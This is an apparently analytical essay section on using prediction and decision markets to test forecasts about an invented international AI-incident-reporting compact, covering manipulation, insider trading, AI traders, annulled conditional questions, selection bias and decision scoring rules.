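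### What manipulation costs

Suppose a lobbyist wants the compact to look likely to succeed and spends $916 on 1,386 yes shares, which pushes question 1 from 50% to 80%. If the true chance is 50%, those shares are worth $693 on average, so the lobbyist loses $223 on average. Someone who knows the true chance can then bring the price back to 50% by buying 1,386 no shares for $470, for an average profit of $223.

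The lobbyist's expected loss equals the other trader's expected gain. This transfer is the core of Hanson's defence of markets against manipulation, because people who trade to mislead others add money to the market, and that attracts better-informed traders. In Hanson's model, manipulation has no effect on the price if the other traders know how strongly the manipulators want to bias it. If they don't know, the price becomes less informative but isn't wrong on average.

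But the defence needs an informed trader who is paying attention, and that trader earns very little by correcting a small push. With b at $1,000, pushing the price from 50% to 55% costs $105 and has an expected loss of only $5. The trader who corrects the price can expect to gain only that $5, which is too little to justify much research.

Rasooly and Rozzi tested pushes of this size. In each of their 817 Manifold markets, they randomly chose to raise the price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. If other traders had corrected the price completely, the ten-point gap between the raised and lowered groups would have closed.

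| Time since the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

One explanation is that traders treat the price itself as evidence. In a simulation, Rasooly and Rozzi found that traders undid less of the push the more they learned from the price, and none of it when they based their beliefs entirely on the price.

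Larger markets recovered faster. Within a week, markets with at least the median number of traders undid 33% of the push, and smaller ones undid 17%. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus undid 47%, against 23% for the rest, perhaps because traders had another estimate to compare with the price. The evidence for that difference is weak (p = 0.096), and the researchers couldn't randomly assign questions to Metaculus.

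A repeat of the experiment pushed prices by four points in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. The average push cost about $16. Prices may have recovered somewhat faster than in the first experiment, but the effect was still visible after six days.

Earlier evidence was more favourable to Hanson. When the economist Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled large bets at racetracks, their effect vanished within about 20 minutes. A 2004 review concluded that manipulation had little effect on prediction markets beyond a short transition. The Manifold result is more relevant to governance questions, since markets on those questions are small and slow. It may understate the problem, because the study left out questions that would resolve after 2025. Rasooly and Rozzi accept that very long-running markets may be easier to manipulate. However, the study tested only small price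 changes, and traders may be quicker to distrust a sudden jump of 30 points.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, rejects Hanson's view that manipulation isn't a problem. It accepts that manipulators lose money in the market over time but says they can earn more elsewhere. A lobby group could easily consider $223 a cheap way to get an 80% forecast into the news.

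Conditional prices are even cheaper to manipulate. Pushing question 2 from 50% to 80% costs the lobbyist nothing if the two countries don't both endorse the compact. If the chance that both endorse it is 10%, the lobbyist's expected loss falls from $223 to $22.

The supporter and the critic can reduce the risk by publishing a panel's forecast beside the price. They can also agree to use the average price over several weeks instead of a single day's price, and to ignore differences of about five points.

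Traders may also try to manipulate the resolution. Polymarket settles questions by a vote among people who own a particular cryptocurrency. According to Astral Codex Ten, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States waited until Polymarket's staff were away, then pushed the voters to resolve the question as yes. They argued that an apparent agreement a month earlier, which had since fallen apart, should have counted. A market on the compact could face a similar dispute over what counts as an endorsement, so the sponsor should name someone with no money in the market to resolve it.

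### Traders who know or decide the answer

Some of the people best able to forecast the compact will be working on it. Whether they should trade depends partly on whether they can influence the outcome or only predict it.

An official who has read China's private reply to Britain can foresee the answer to question 1. If the official trades, the price becomes more accurate. Astral Codex Ten therefore regards insider trading as bad for other traders but good for people who want information, and Hanson also recommends letting decision-makers and their advisers trade. But other traders may leave if they expect to lose to insiders, which would leave even fewer people trading. The official's trades may also reveal a secret. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes this happening with military plans.

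The problem is worse if the trader can change the answer. Suppose both countries have endorsed the compact, China has published its incident report, and the American report is due. If the price of question 2 is 10%, the American official in charge could buy yes shares until the price is close to 100%, publish a report on a trivial fault, and make about $2,300. An official who had bet on no could delay the report until after the deadline. The critic would then seem to have been right about the compact when the market had caused the failure.

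AI companies have already dealt with insider trading. In February 2026, OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). An analytics firm had also identified 77 suspicious positions on events related to OpenAI, held by 60 accounts. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. The pattern suggests inside knowledge but doesn't prove it.

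OpenAI had recently changed its rules to ban such bets explicitly. But Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) found few with explicit rules among the more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses contacted in March. Bets on government decisions raise similar suspicions. In October Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026).

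For the compact, the sponsor could ban trading by anyone who can influence the endorsement or the reports, including staff at the AI companies whose incidents the governments would publish. People who have inside knowledge but no influence are a harder case, because they may hold most of the information in a thin market. Hanson would rather let other traders see how an interested group is trading than ban the group. Officials whose employers allow it could trade from labelled accounts, so that others can interpret their bets. A small subsidy also limits the temptation. With b at $1,000, someone who knows the answer to a question priced at 50% can take at most $693 from the market maker, though they could win more if other traders pushed the price the wrong way.

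### AI systems as traders

AI forecasters can take the place of some of the missing traders. They can watch hundreds of questions at once and respond to news within minutes, and if the market has a market maker, even one of them is enough for trading to happen. A sponsor could give several AI systems small accounts and have each trade whenever its forecast differs enough from the price.

Forecasting well isn't enough to make money, however. In a test reported in *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six leading models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days, and all lost between 16% and 31%. Newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues also replayed an AI agent's past forecasts on Polymarket with different betting rules, and the results suggest one reason for the losses. Staking the same amount on every forecast that seemed profitable lost 10.7%. Staking more where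 the forecast differed most from the price lost 55.5%, because some of the largest differences were the agent's own mistakes. A system that also filtered out weak bets and limited its risks gained 15.9%, though on only 42 trades.

Profit-seeking AI traders may also ignore governance questions for the same reasons that people do. Wang and colleagues' agent skips markets with little money in them and ranks the rest by expected return per month. If p is the agent's forecast, q the price and T the number of days until the question resolves, the ranking is

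Score = (p/q − 1) × 30/T

A football contract that costs 50 cents, is worth 51 and resolves tomorrow scores 60%. If the agent gives question 1 a 50% chance and the price is 40%, the error is much larger, but the score is only 1.9% because the deadline is 390 days away. The agent takes the four best bets in each round, so it would probably never trade on the compact. A larger b would get the market past the agent's filter for small markets, but it wouldn't change this score.

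AI traders may not protect a thin market from manipulation. Automated programs already did a large part of the trading on Manifold during Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, yet many of the experiment's price manipulations still had an effect two months later. Those programs were probably much simpler than today's AI systems, but a more capable system can also fail to correct a manipulated price if it relies on that price. GPT-4.5, for example, mostly copied market forecasts when it could see them. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake and together push the price towards it. The sponsor should therefore use different models and have each record its forecast before it sees the price.

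## When the condition is never met

Question 2 tests the critic's strongest objection to the Manchester Compact, that the United States and China would endorse it and still keep AI incidents from the public. But the critic gives endorsement only a 10% chance, which means a 90% chance that question 2 will be annulled and no one will be scored on it. Even the supporter puts the chance of annulment at 60%.

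### Objections that rarely get a test

Critics of an ambitious plan often argue that governments won't adopt it and that it would fail if they did. Rodriguez and Cox reported an estimate that Plan A, the proposed US–China deal to slow AI development, has a 5 to 20% chance of happening in some form. If that estimate is right, a forecast of how the deal would break down has at least an 80% chance of never being scored.

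Annulment leaves the forecaster with no feedback. Suppose a critic makes twenty objections like question 2, each about a different plan with a 10% chance of adoption. On average, two will get a score, and if the adoptions are independent, there is a 12% chance that none will. Two scores are too few to separate judgement from luck, so a critic could have poor judgement for years without noticing it.

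Forecasting an outcome both with and without the condition provides some feedback whether or not the condition is met. Forecasters paid by Open Philanthropy in 2020 expected the United States to rank 19.9 on average in the World Happiness Report if Donald Trump won that year's election and 18.4 if he didn't. He lost, and the country ranked 15th. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts* points out that the error was about twice the gap between the two forecasts, which is a good reason not to trust the gap. For COVID deaths, the error was about 13 times the gap. A large error can therefore discredit a pair of forecasts, but a small error wouldn't confirm them.

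This partial check is possible for the critic's claim that the compact would make companies more secretive, because companies will publish or withhold accounts of their failures with or without a compact. Question 2 can't be checked this way, since governments can't report under a compact they haven't joined.

### What a trader would earn

Suppose question 2 trades at 40%. A trader who shares the critic's beliefs thinks the right price is 15%, so they buy a "no" contract for 60 cents.

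- If both countries endorse the compact, the contract is worth 85 cents to this trader, for an expected gain of 25 cents.
- The chance of endorsement is 10%, so the expected gain is 2.5 cents overall.
- That is a return of 4.2% on 60 cents.
- The refund comes at the end of December 2027, about thirteen months from now. At 4% interest, 60 cents would earn 2.6 cents by then.

The trader would earn about as much from a savings account. If both countries endorse the compact, the trader may have to wait another year for the reports.

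A trader who shares the supporter's beliefs can expect a much higher return. They buy "yes" for 40 cents, expect to gain 20 cents if both countries endorse, and give endorsement a 40% chance, so their expected gain is 8 cents, or 20% of the price. People who expect governments to adopt a plan therefore have more reason to bet on what it would do, and many of them will be its supporters. The price of question 2 could stay too close to the supporter's estimate even if just as many people agree with the critic.

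The problem gets worse quickly as the condition becomes less likely. In this table, the trader always believes that question 2 should trade at 15%, and the interest is for thirteen months.

| Chance that both countries endorse | Expected gain on a "no" bought for 60¢ | Return | Price of question 2 above which "no" beats 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10¢ | 16.7% | 23% |
| 10% | 2.5¢ | 4.2% | 41% |
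| 5% | 1.25¢ | 2.1% | 54% |
| 1% | 0.25¢ | 0.4% | 84% |

If endorsement has a 1% chance, question 2 could trade at 80%, and a trader who thought the probability was 15% would still have no financial reason to correct the price.

These returns are for a single contract, and they shrink as the trader moves the price. With an automated market maker whose b is $1,000, pushing question 2 from 40% to 15% would cost $981. At a 10% chance of endorsement, the expected gain is $15, while the same money would earn more than $40 in interest. A larger subsidy would raise the cost and the gain without improving the return.

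The sponsor could instead invest the stakes in bonds and return them with interest, so the 2.5 cents would be a gain on top of the interest. Manifold lets traders borrow play money against their open bets, which also frees some of their stakes. But a market needs more than ten traders to qualify for these loans, and one on question 2 might not have that many.

When a market refunds bets but keeps the fees, traders can expect to lose money even if they correct a wrong price. In 2024 a Manifold market estimated Kamala Harris's chance of winning the presidency with each possible running mate. Harris could pick only one, so nearly all the bets would be refunded, and Manifold kept its fees on them. In *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage*, a trader describes moving the estimate for Gretchen Whitmer from 38% to 44% with 140 units of play money, worth 14 to 20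 cents. The trader only wanted to bring an implausible price back to Harris's overall chance of winning, and expected to lose about 3 units in fees. Manifold's politics newsletter then cited the new price as evidence that Harris should consider Whitmer.

Traders keep half the usual incentive when a condition has an even chance of being met, such as a particular party winning an election. The trader's conclusion that people should almost never take conditional markets seriously therefore goes too far for those conditions. But question 2 is much closer to the Whitmer case, because endorsement has a 10% chance.

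Refunds cause a different distortion when the people who decide whether to meet the condition are watching the price. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* gives the example of someone who asks a market whether they would be happy with a virtual reality headset, and won't buy it if the price is low. Suppose Britain would likewise abandon the compact if question 2 fell below 20%. A trader who thinks the right price is 10% gains nothing by pushing it below 20%, because Britain would drop the compact and the trader's bet would be refunded. If other traders pushed the price back up and the compact went ahead, the trader could still lose. So the trader stops above 20%, or doesn't bet at all. The essay suggests settling at the last market price instead of giving refunds, but anyone able to control that price could then profit from it.

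### Why traders have to give back their profits

When a market annuls a question, it has to take back profits as well as return stakes. Suppose Ann buys 100 "yes" contracts on question 2 at 40 cents each, and Ben takes the other side at 60 cents. The platform now holds $40 from Ann and $60 from Ben. The price then rises to 60 cents, and Ann sells her contracts to Carla for $60, a profit of $20.

If the two countries don't both endorse the compact, Ben and Carla should each get $60 back. But the platform holds only $100, and the missing $20 is Ann's profit. If she has already withdrawn it, the platform has to recover the $20 from her or pay it itself.

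A platform can avoid this by locking up profits until it knows whether the condition has been met. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) argues that this makes people less likely to trade, because they can't use their winnings for other bets. Manifold instead takes the profits back when a market is annulled, which can leave a trader with a negative balance. That is tolerable with play money, but much less so with real money. According to *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), Manifold had to ban annulment when it planned to let people win cash. It has since dropped the cash scheme, but only its moderators and staff can annul a market, and it tells users not to create markets that depend on annulment.

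The essay's remedy is to trade contracts on combinations of events, like the compact's three contracts, so that nobody has to reverse a trade. If Ann makes the equivalent trades with these, she gets her whole stake back when she sells, and keeps contracts that pay $20 if both countries endorse. If the market price implies a 25% chance of endorsement, she can sell those contracts for $5 immediately.

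Manifold users have proposed a similar design, in which traders could buy shares that pay out if the question is annulled (*Will Manifold implement N/A shares by EOY 2025?*). The price of those shares would also show how likely annulment is.

Combination contracts solve the accounting problem, but they don't make question 2 more attractive to the critic. At the earlier prices, the contract that pays if the countries don't both endorse costs 75 cents and is worth 90 cents to the critic, a 20% return. A critic with limited money would buy that contract and wouldn't move the price of question 2.

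### How often platforms annul conditional questions

Annulment is simpler for forecasting websites that don't use money, because they have no profits to reverse. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* states that the site voids a question without scoring it if the condition doesn't occur. Metaculus usually asks for a pair of forecasts and scores only the one whose condition came true (*Introducing Conditional Pairs*, 2023), so at least half of these forecasts are never scored. Metaculus has annulled only about 8% of all its questions.

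Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024, consisted entirely of such pairs. It lists 50, so at least 50 of its 100 forecasts could not count. In one Metaculus pair, 16 forecasters estimated the chance of faithless electors, who vote against the candidate they pledged to support, in the 2024 American election. They gave 51% if the election came to be considered fraudulent and 45% if it didn't. The election did not come to be considered fraudulent, and Metaculus resolved the 45% forecast as no and annulled the other, which left the six-point difference untested.

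A rate of one half doesn't show how often the more ambitious condition is the one that fails. In a small example from 2020, amanda@ought posted four pairs of forecasts for the research organisation Ought in *Possible Worlds Series*. Two depended on Trump's re-election, one on California passing a ballot measure about app-based drivers, and one on a COVID-19 human challenge trial, in which volunteers are deliberately infected, being run before 5 February 2021. California passed the measure, but Trump lost and the first challenge trial began a month too late, in March 2021. In three of the four pairs, the forecast that assumed the event would happen was therefore never tested.

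### Questions that can replace an untestable one

If the countries don't endorse the compact, removing the condition doesn't help test the forecasts about incident reports. The question would then be whether both countries will endorse the compact and both will publish reports, which always gets an answer. The supporter gives this 24% and the critic 1.5%, so without endorsement their Brier scores are 0.058 and 0.0002. The critic's score is nearly perfect only because the critic was right about endorsement, which question 1 already covers.

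The parties can keep the condition but weaken it. They might ask whether, if at least five G20 governments endorse the compact, at least half of those governments will publish an incident report within twelve months. In the invented example, the critic gives this condition a 70% chance of being met. A trader who disagreed with the price by the same 25 cents would then expect a return of 29% instead of 4.2%.

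But this question is less relevant to the objection, which is about two rival powers. Canada and Japan might publish reports while China refuses. The parties can estimate how much relevance they have lost by writing down, in advance, how each answer would change their forecasts for question 2:

| | Supporter's forecast | Critic's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| If at least half of the governments publish | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
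| If fewer than half publish | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

A failure among the willing governments would narrow the disagreement by a third, mostly because the supporter would change their mind. A success would barely affect either party. A local version has the same weakness. If one country already requires incident reports by law, forecasters can ask whether its government publishes them, but that government doesn't have to worry about what a rival is hiding.

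Questions about earlier steps need no condition. The parties could ask whether the standards that Britain's AI Security Institute should propose this month will include public incident reports. They could also ask whether the compact's text will require governments to publish such reports. If it doesn't, question 2 will very probably resolve no even if both countries sign. Including the requirement would do little to weaken the critic's objection, which was always that governments would break their promises.

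A more direct test is whether the American or Chinese government will publish a report on an incident at one of its own AI companies before the November 2027 summit. The critic would find such a report hard to explain. If neither government publishes one, the supporter could reply that neither wants to go first, and that the compact is meant to solve this problem by having them report together.

Forecasters can also ask the same question about many similar jurisdictions. Suppose fifty states and countries each have a 10% chance of passing a law on AI incident reports next year. On average, five will pass one, and if their decisions are independent, the chance that none will is 0.5%. Legislatures copy one another, so the chance of none is actually higher, but it is still far below the 90% chance that question 2 goes untested. Five or more results would also give the parties a rough base rate,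 which they can't get from a single compact.

Places that pass such laws may be the ones already most willing to publish, which would bias the base rate. Choosing the places at random would remove this bias, but governments don't pass laws at random. Even an unbiased base rate for domestic laws might be too optimistic for an agreement between rivals.

If no substitute is close enough, the parties can ask other people for forecasts on question 2 itself. Suppose eight outsiders answer without seeing anyone else's estimate, and all give between 10% and 25%. The supporter then has a reason to reconsider 60%, particularly if those outsiders have done well on conditional questions whose conditions were met. But agreement is weaker evidence than an outcome, because people can agree and all be wrong, as both superforecasters and experts were about AI's progress in mathematics.

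AI systems can supply some of these estimates, though they have been worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander notes that prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions partly because of the need for refunds, but an AI system can answer one without anybody placing a bet. The supporter and the critic should record how far the outside forecasters agree, whoever they are, but still mark question 2 as annulled if the countries don't endorse the compact.

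## When a conditional forecast does not show what a plan would cause

Even if the United States and China do endorse the Manchester Compact, and forecasters judge every probability perfectly, their forecasts may not show what the compact would do. In a new invented case, the critic claims that the compact would make a major AI accident by 2035 more likely. These are the true probabilities:

- There is an even chance that advanced AI will prove hard to control.
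- If it does, alarmed governments will endorse the compact 60% of the time. If AI proves easy to control, they will endorse it only 10% of the time.
- The compact halves the chance of an accident either way, from 20% to 10% if AI is hard to control and from 2% to 1% if it is easy.

| | Both endorse | They don't both endorse |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 50% × 60% = 30% | 50% × 40% = 20% |
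| AI is easy to control | 50% × 10% = 5% | 50% × 90% = 45% |
| Total | 35% | 65% |
| Accident, and AI is hard to control | 30% × 10% = 3% | 20% × 20% = 4% |
| Accident, and AI is easy to control | 5% × 1% = 0.05% | 45% × 2% = 0.9% |
| Total chance of an accident | 3.05% | 4.9% |
| Chance of an accident, given the column | 3.05/35 = 8.7% | 4.9/65 = 7.5% |

The correct conditional forecasts are therefore 8.7% with the compact and 7.5% without it. A proper scoring rule rewards anyone who gives these forecasts. They make the critic look right, even though the compact halves the risk in every possible world.

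To find the compact's effect, we have to assume that how hard AI is to control doesn't influence whether the governments endorse the compact. If both governments always endorsed it, the chance of an accident would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. If they never endorsed it, the chance would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%.

The two pairs of figures differ because of selection bias. Governments sign more often in worlds where AI is hard to control, so learning of an endorsement raises the probability that AI is hard to control from 50% to 86%, while learning of a refusal lowers it to 31%.

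Selection bias can also favour the supporter. Suppose governments endorse the compact 60% of the time when AI is easy to control, because signing then requires little of them, and 10% of the time when it is hard. The conditional forecasts become 2.3% with the compact and 14.5% without it. The compact then seems to cut the risk by a factor of about six, although it still only halves the risk.

### A pause that looks dangerous

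The same thing happens with real forecasts about AI governance. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes asking Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, about a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI in the United States before the end of 2026. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event that did over $1 billion in damage if the law passed, and 8% if it didn't.

Claude Opus 5 gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing. It reasoned that Congress would pass the law within weeks only after a severe shock, which would probably cause the damages too. It didn't expect the pause itself to cause disasters. Its forecast was a sensible answer to the question, but a policymaker who saw only the two numbers would conclude that pausing was reckless.

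Sometimes the outcome causes people to adopt the plan. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, imagines a treaty that is meant to reduce carbon emissions but has no effect. If emissions rise, the climate gets worse and frightened voters demand the treaty. Traders would correctly expect higher emissions with the treaty than without it.

Dynomight gives a real example from 2022, when play-money markets implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. The obvious explanation for the gap is that NATO and Russian aircraft would clash. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to take other risks. The prices don't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

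If the question counts only accidents after the endorsement deadline, an accident that frightened governments into signing can't count against the compact. But a hidden cause of both endorsement and accidents can still bias the forecasts. In the invented case, the difficulty of controlling AI would do this even if every accident came years after the summit.

### The two coins

A decision market is a set of conditional markets whose prices are used to choose between actions. Hanson, who proposed the idea, calls government by decision markets "futarchy". Dynomight argued that the bias would remain even if prices alone determined the decision and no official's private knowledge could affect it. In 2025 a Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, tested this argument with play money.

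Traders could buy contracts on two coins. Everyone knew that coin A landed heads 60% of the time. Coin B landed the same way every time, with a 59% chance that it was always heads. Bailey would reveal which side it landed on 24 hours before trading closed, then flip whichever coin had the higher contract price. Contracts on that coin paid out if it landed heads, and traders in the other market got their money back.

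Coin A was the better bet before the reveal, by one percentage point, but *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the price of coin B rose to 90%. Another user created extra markets that might have corrected the price, but they didn't.

The traders were acting sensibly. If coin B turned out to always land heads, its price would rise, Bailey would flip it, and they would win. If it turned out to always land tails, its price would collapse, Bailey would flip coin A, and they would get a refund instead of taking a loss.

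A trader might still worry that the wrong coin would have the higher price at the close. Let α be the chance of this, whichever kind of coin B is, and let U be the price of a contract on B before the reveal. The expected profit is

0.59 × (1 − α) × (1 − U) − 0.41 × α × U

and the trader breaks even when

U = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

| Chance that the wrong coin has the higher price (α) | Break-even price of coin B |
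|---|---|
| 0% | 100¢ |
| 5% | 96¢ |
| 14% | 90¢ |
| 50% | 59¢ |

The price equals the true probability only if the choice of coin is no better than random. The earlier price is more misleading when the market is better at choosing a coin after the reveal.

In this experiment the misleading price did no damage, because the reveal corrected it before Bailey had to choose. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which it would. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends at once and a 1 in 30 chance that somebody reveals the nature of coin B. The two events are equally likely to come first. If traders care only about expected profit, they break even on coin B when

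½ × (0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

This gives coin B a price of 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for coin A, so the market selects the worse coin if trading ends before the reveal. Choosing a coin that is one point worse hardly matters, but the same calculation puts coin B above 60 cents even if its chance of heads is 43%.

Manifold's newsletter accepts that the design misleads but compares it to gerrymandering, a fault that careful rules can limit. It objects that people rarely know a policy's odds exactly, that somebody has to reveal the answer before trading closes, and that a real government could consult several markets or a council instead of following one price. The first objection matters less than the other two, because the exact odds only make the error easy to see.

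The newsletter describes a second experiment, in which Manifold's traders used decision markets to play rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles and won 4–3. This is weak evidence, as the newsletter partly acknowledges, because a player who chose at random would win a best-of-seven match half the time.

### What Hanson's remedies require

Hanson's much earlier slides on splitting a dollar into contracts on war and troop movements already list "decision selection bias" as a potential problem. In his reply to Dynomight, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the price of coin B is badly biased in both versions and that nobody should base a decision on it. But he argues that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then arrives, and somebody then makes a decision that depends on that information.

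Hanson's earlier post *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example of a board deciding whether to fire a chief executive. Traders have only a rough idea of what the company would be worth with and without the executive, but the board will know both values exactly when it decides. The conditional prices can then favour keeping an executive whom the company should fire. Hanson chose the numbers to produce a worst case. He also tried many other relationships between the two values and concluded that the prices rarely favour the wrong decision.

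Across the two posts, he recommends several precautions:

- Let decision-makers and their advisers trade, or publish what they know.
- Announce when the decision will happen, and use only prices from a short period just before it.
- Pay traders more for information just before that period, so that they don't hold it back.
- If the date is uncertain, open a new market before each possible date, and make "wait" one of the options.
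- Reject about 5% of accepted proposals at random, so that traders can see what happens without them.

As a reader pointed out under the post, the last precaution also requires a market specifically on the cases where chance blocks an endorsement. Suppose chance blocked 5% of endorsements of the compact. Those cases would make up less than 3% of all cases without a compact, so they would raise the conditional forecast of an accident without it only from 7.5% to 7.8%. Among the cases where governments wanted to endorse the compact, however, the risk of an accident would be 17.4% if chance stopped them and 8.7% if it didn't. This comparison correctly shows that the compact halves the risk in the worlds where governments want it.

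A later argument against decision markets is that traders can create the bias themselves, even if no outside information arrives and the price alone determines the decision. For example, a market might approve or reject an expensive and slightly harmful policy according to which choice traders expect to leave the country richer. If traders believe that the market approves such a policy only when the economy is strong, they will take approval as a sign of a strong economy. They will then pay more for contracts that depend on approval, which leads the market to approve the policy. Traders who know something about the economy profit while the country pays for the policy, so on this argument decision markets would burden whoever uses them.

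This argument is weaker than the two-coin experiment. It shows that such a belief could sustain itself, but not that traders would come to share it, and there is no clear case of this happening. If the closing price already reflects what everyone knows about the economy, traders learn nothing more from approval. The argument is strongest when each trader knows a little and must bet before learning from the others, which is also when a market would be most useful.

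The compact satisfies few of Hanson's conditions. The G20 summit in November 2027 gives traders a known date, and a price from the hour before the leaders meet would be less biased than one from the spring. But a country that declines to endorse the compact at the summit can still do so in December. Officials will have read intelligence reports and private accounts of AI incidents that traders haven't seen, and few governments would let those officials trade. The leaders are also unlikely to base their decisions solely on the market price.

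Timing matters even more, because people judge critiques of a plan before governments decide on it, often a year or more before, and most of the relevant information arrives between the forecast and the decision. Dynomight's warning therefore applies almost in full to these forecasts. Hanson's remedies better suit an organisation that sets its own dates and can tell traders what it knows.

FutureSearch lists similar conditions for reading a conditional forecast as showing what a decision would cause: one person decides, that person gives the forecaster the relevant background, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. A charity choosing whether to make a grant meets all four. The compact involves at least two governments, which will not brief the forecaster, and any of them could later withdraw.

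### Asking about the common cause

If the supporter and the critic know what makes governments sign and also affects accidents, they can put it in the question. They ask for the chance of an accident in each of four cases: AI is hard or easy to control, with the compact or without it. They also ask how likely AI is to be hard to control. Writing C for the common cause and do(A) for an endorsement that happens regardless of circumstances,

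P(B given do(A)) = P(C) × P(B given A and C) + P(not C) × P(B given A and not C)

In the invented example, this formula gives 5.5% with endorsement and 11% without. It must weight the cases by the overall probability that AI is hard to control, not by that probability in worlds where governments sign.

Outcomes can test only one of the four forecasts, and only if people can tell afterwards whether AI was hard to control. That is difficult to define, so the parties would probably use a substitute, such as whether an independent evaluator finds by mid-2027 that leading models often evade monitoring. Suppose this substitute matches the real difficulty 80% of the time:

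| | With the compact | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds that models often evade monitoring | 9.6% | 13.5% |
| Evaluator doesn't find this | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Weighted average | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| True causal figure | 5.5% | 11% |

The average now has the right sign, but the compact appears to reduce the risk by less than a tenth, when it actually reduces it by half. Much of the bias remains because the measure of the common cause is imperfect.

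Choosing what to include is also difficult. Dynomight warns that the question should cover everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, but nothing that the decision itself changes. For example, the compact is supposed to increase the number of AI incidents that companies report. If the question included the 2028 count as a measure of danger, it would compare worlds with equal numbers of reports and partly hide the compact's effect. Dynomight advises against this remedy for these reasons, while conceding that most of social science relies on it.

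To discuss causes at all, the supporter and the critic have little alternative but to each write down the two or three most likely common causes of the plan's adoption and the outcome before giving forecasts. If the critic's claim of harm disappears once the forecast questions include one of these causes, the claim probably rested on selection. If it survives, the supporter can still suggest a cause that both of them missed.

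### Choosing at random

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance alone determines who gets the treatment. If governments tossed a coin to decide whether to adopt the compact, the conditional and causal forecasts would be the same. The coin doesn't have to be fair, as long as somebody knows the probabilities and corrects for them.

In the invented case, governments endorse the compact 60% of the time in dangerous worlds and 10% of the time in safe ones. Divide the chance of each accident under the compact by the chance that governments endorse it in that kind of world:

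0.5 × 0.6 × 10% / 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1% / 0.1 = 5.5%

Weighting each accident by the inverse of the probability of the endorsement that preceded it gives the causal figure. An accident after an endorsement that had a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, which makes up for how rarely such endorsements happen. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so someone has to set them in advance and randomize the endorsements accordingly.

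The same correction removes an incentive to lie. Suppose Britain asks an adviser about two drafts of the compact and will choose whichever has the better chance of working. The adviser believes that draft A has a 50% chance and draft B a 25% chance. If the adviser reports this honestly, Britain chooses A and the adviser expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the adviser claims that A has only a 20% chance, Britain chooses B and the expected score improves to about 0.19, since lower scores are better and B's result is easier to predict. Britain gets the worse draft, and because it never tries A, no result can expose the lie. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) credits Othman and Sandholm with proving in 2010 that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem when forecasts determine the decision.

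The solution is called a decision scoring rule. Britain chooses the better-looking draft with a probability of, say, 90% and the other with a probability of 10%, and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the draft it chose. If φ is that probability for each draft and s is the expected score of the adviser's forecast for it, the adviser expects

φ(A) × s(A)/φ(A) + φ(B) × s(B)/φ(B) = s(A) + s(B)

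The probabilities cancel, so the adviser can't gain by influencing the choice. Honesty now gives an expected score of 0.44 and the lie gives 0.53, which is worse. The adviser doesn't have to know the probabilities, provided both drafts have some chance of being chosen.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) extends this rule, which it credits to Chen and colleagues, to ordinary trading. If Britain chooses a draft and it works, a contract on that draft pays $1 divided by the probability that Britain would choose it. Otherwise the contract pays nothing. Draft B has a 10% chance of being chosen, so a contract on B pays $10 if B is chosen and works. Its expected value is 10% × 25% × $10 = 25 cents, which matches the adviser's 25% probability for B. Traders who bought B get no refund if Britain chooses A, so the market never has to annul trades.

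The disadvantage is that traders' results vary widely. A trader who pays a fair price for that contract loses the whole stake 97.5% of the time. If Britain gave draft B only a 1% chance, the contract would have to pay $100. The proof also assumes that traders care only about their expected profit from each trade, but a company that wants to avoid the stricter draft might be willing to lose money to make that draft look bad.

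A single adviser can instead receive a share of the benefit from whichever draft Britain chooses. The adviser then has an incentive to recommend the better draft, and Britain doesn't have to choose at random. But the payment rewards only a good recommendation, and Britain learns little about how likely the rejected draft was to work.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests choosing at random only one time in a thousand. (EDT, or evidential decision theory, recommends the action that would be the best news.) The rest of the time, traders get refunds and decision makers are free to use the prices. Since traders would seldom be paid, a sponsor who wants to offer them the equivalent of $10,000 must promise $10 million. An insurer might cover that promise for about $10,010, because it would have to pay only one time in a thousand. The sponsor could also run a thousand markets and randomly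 pick one to settle.

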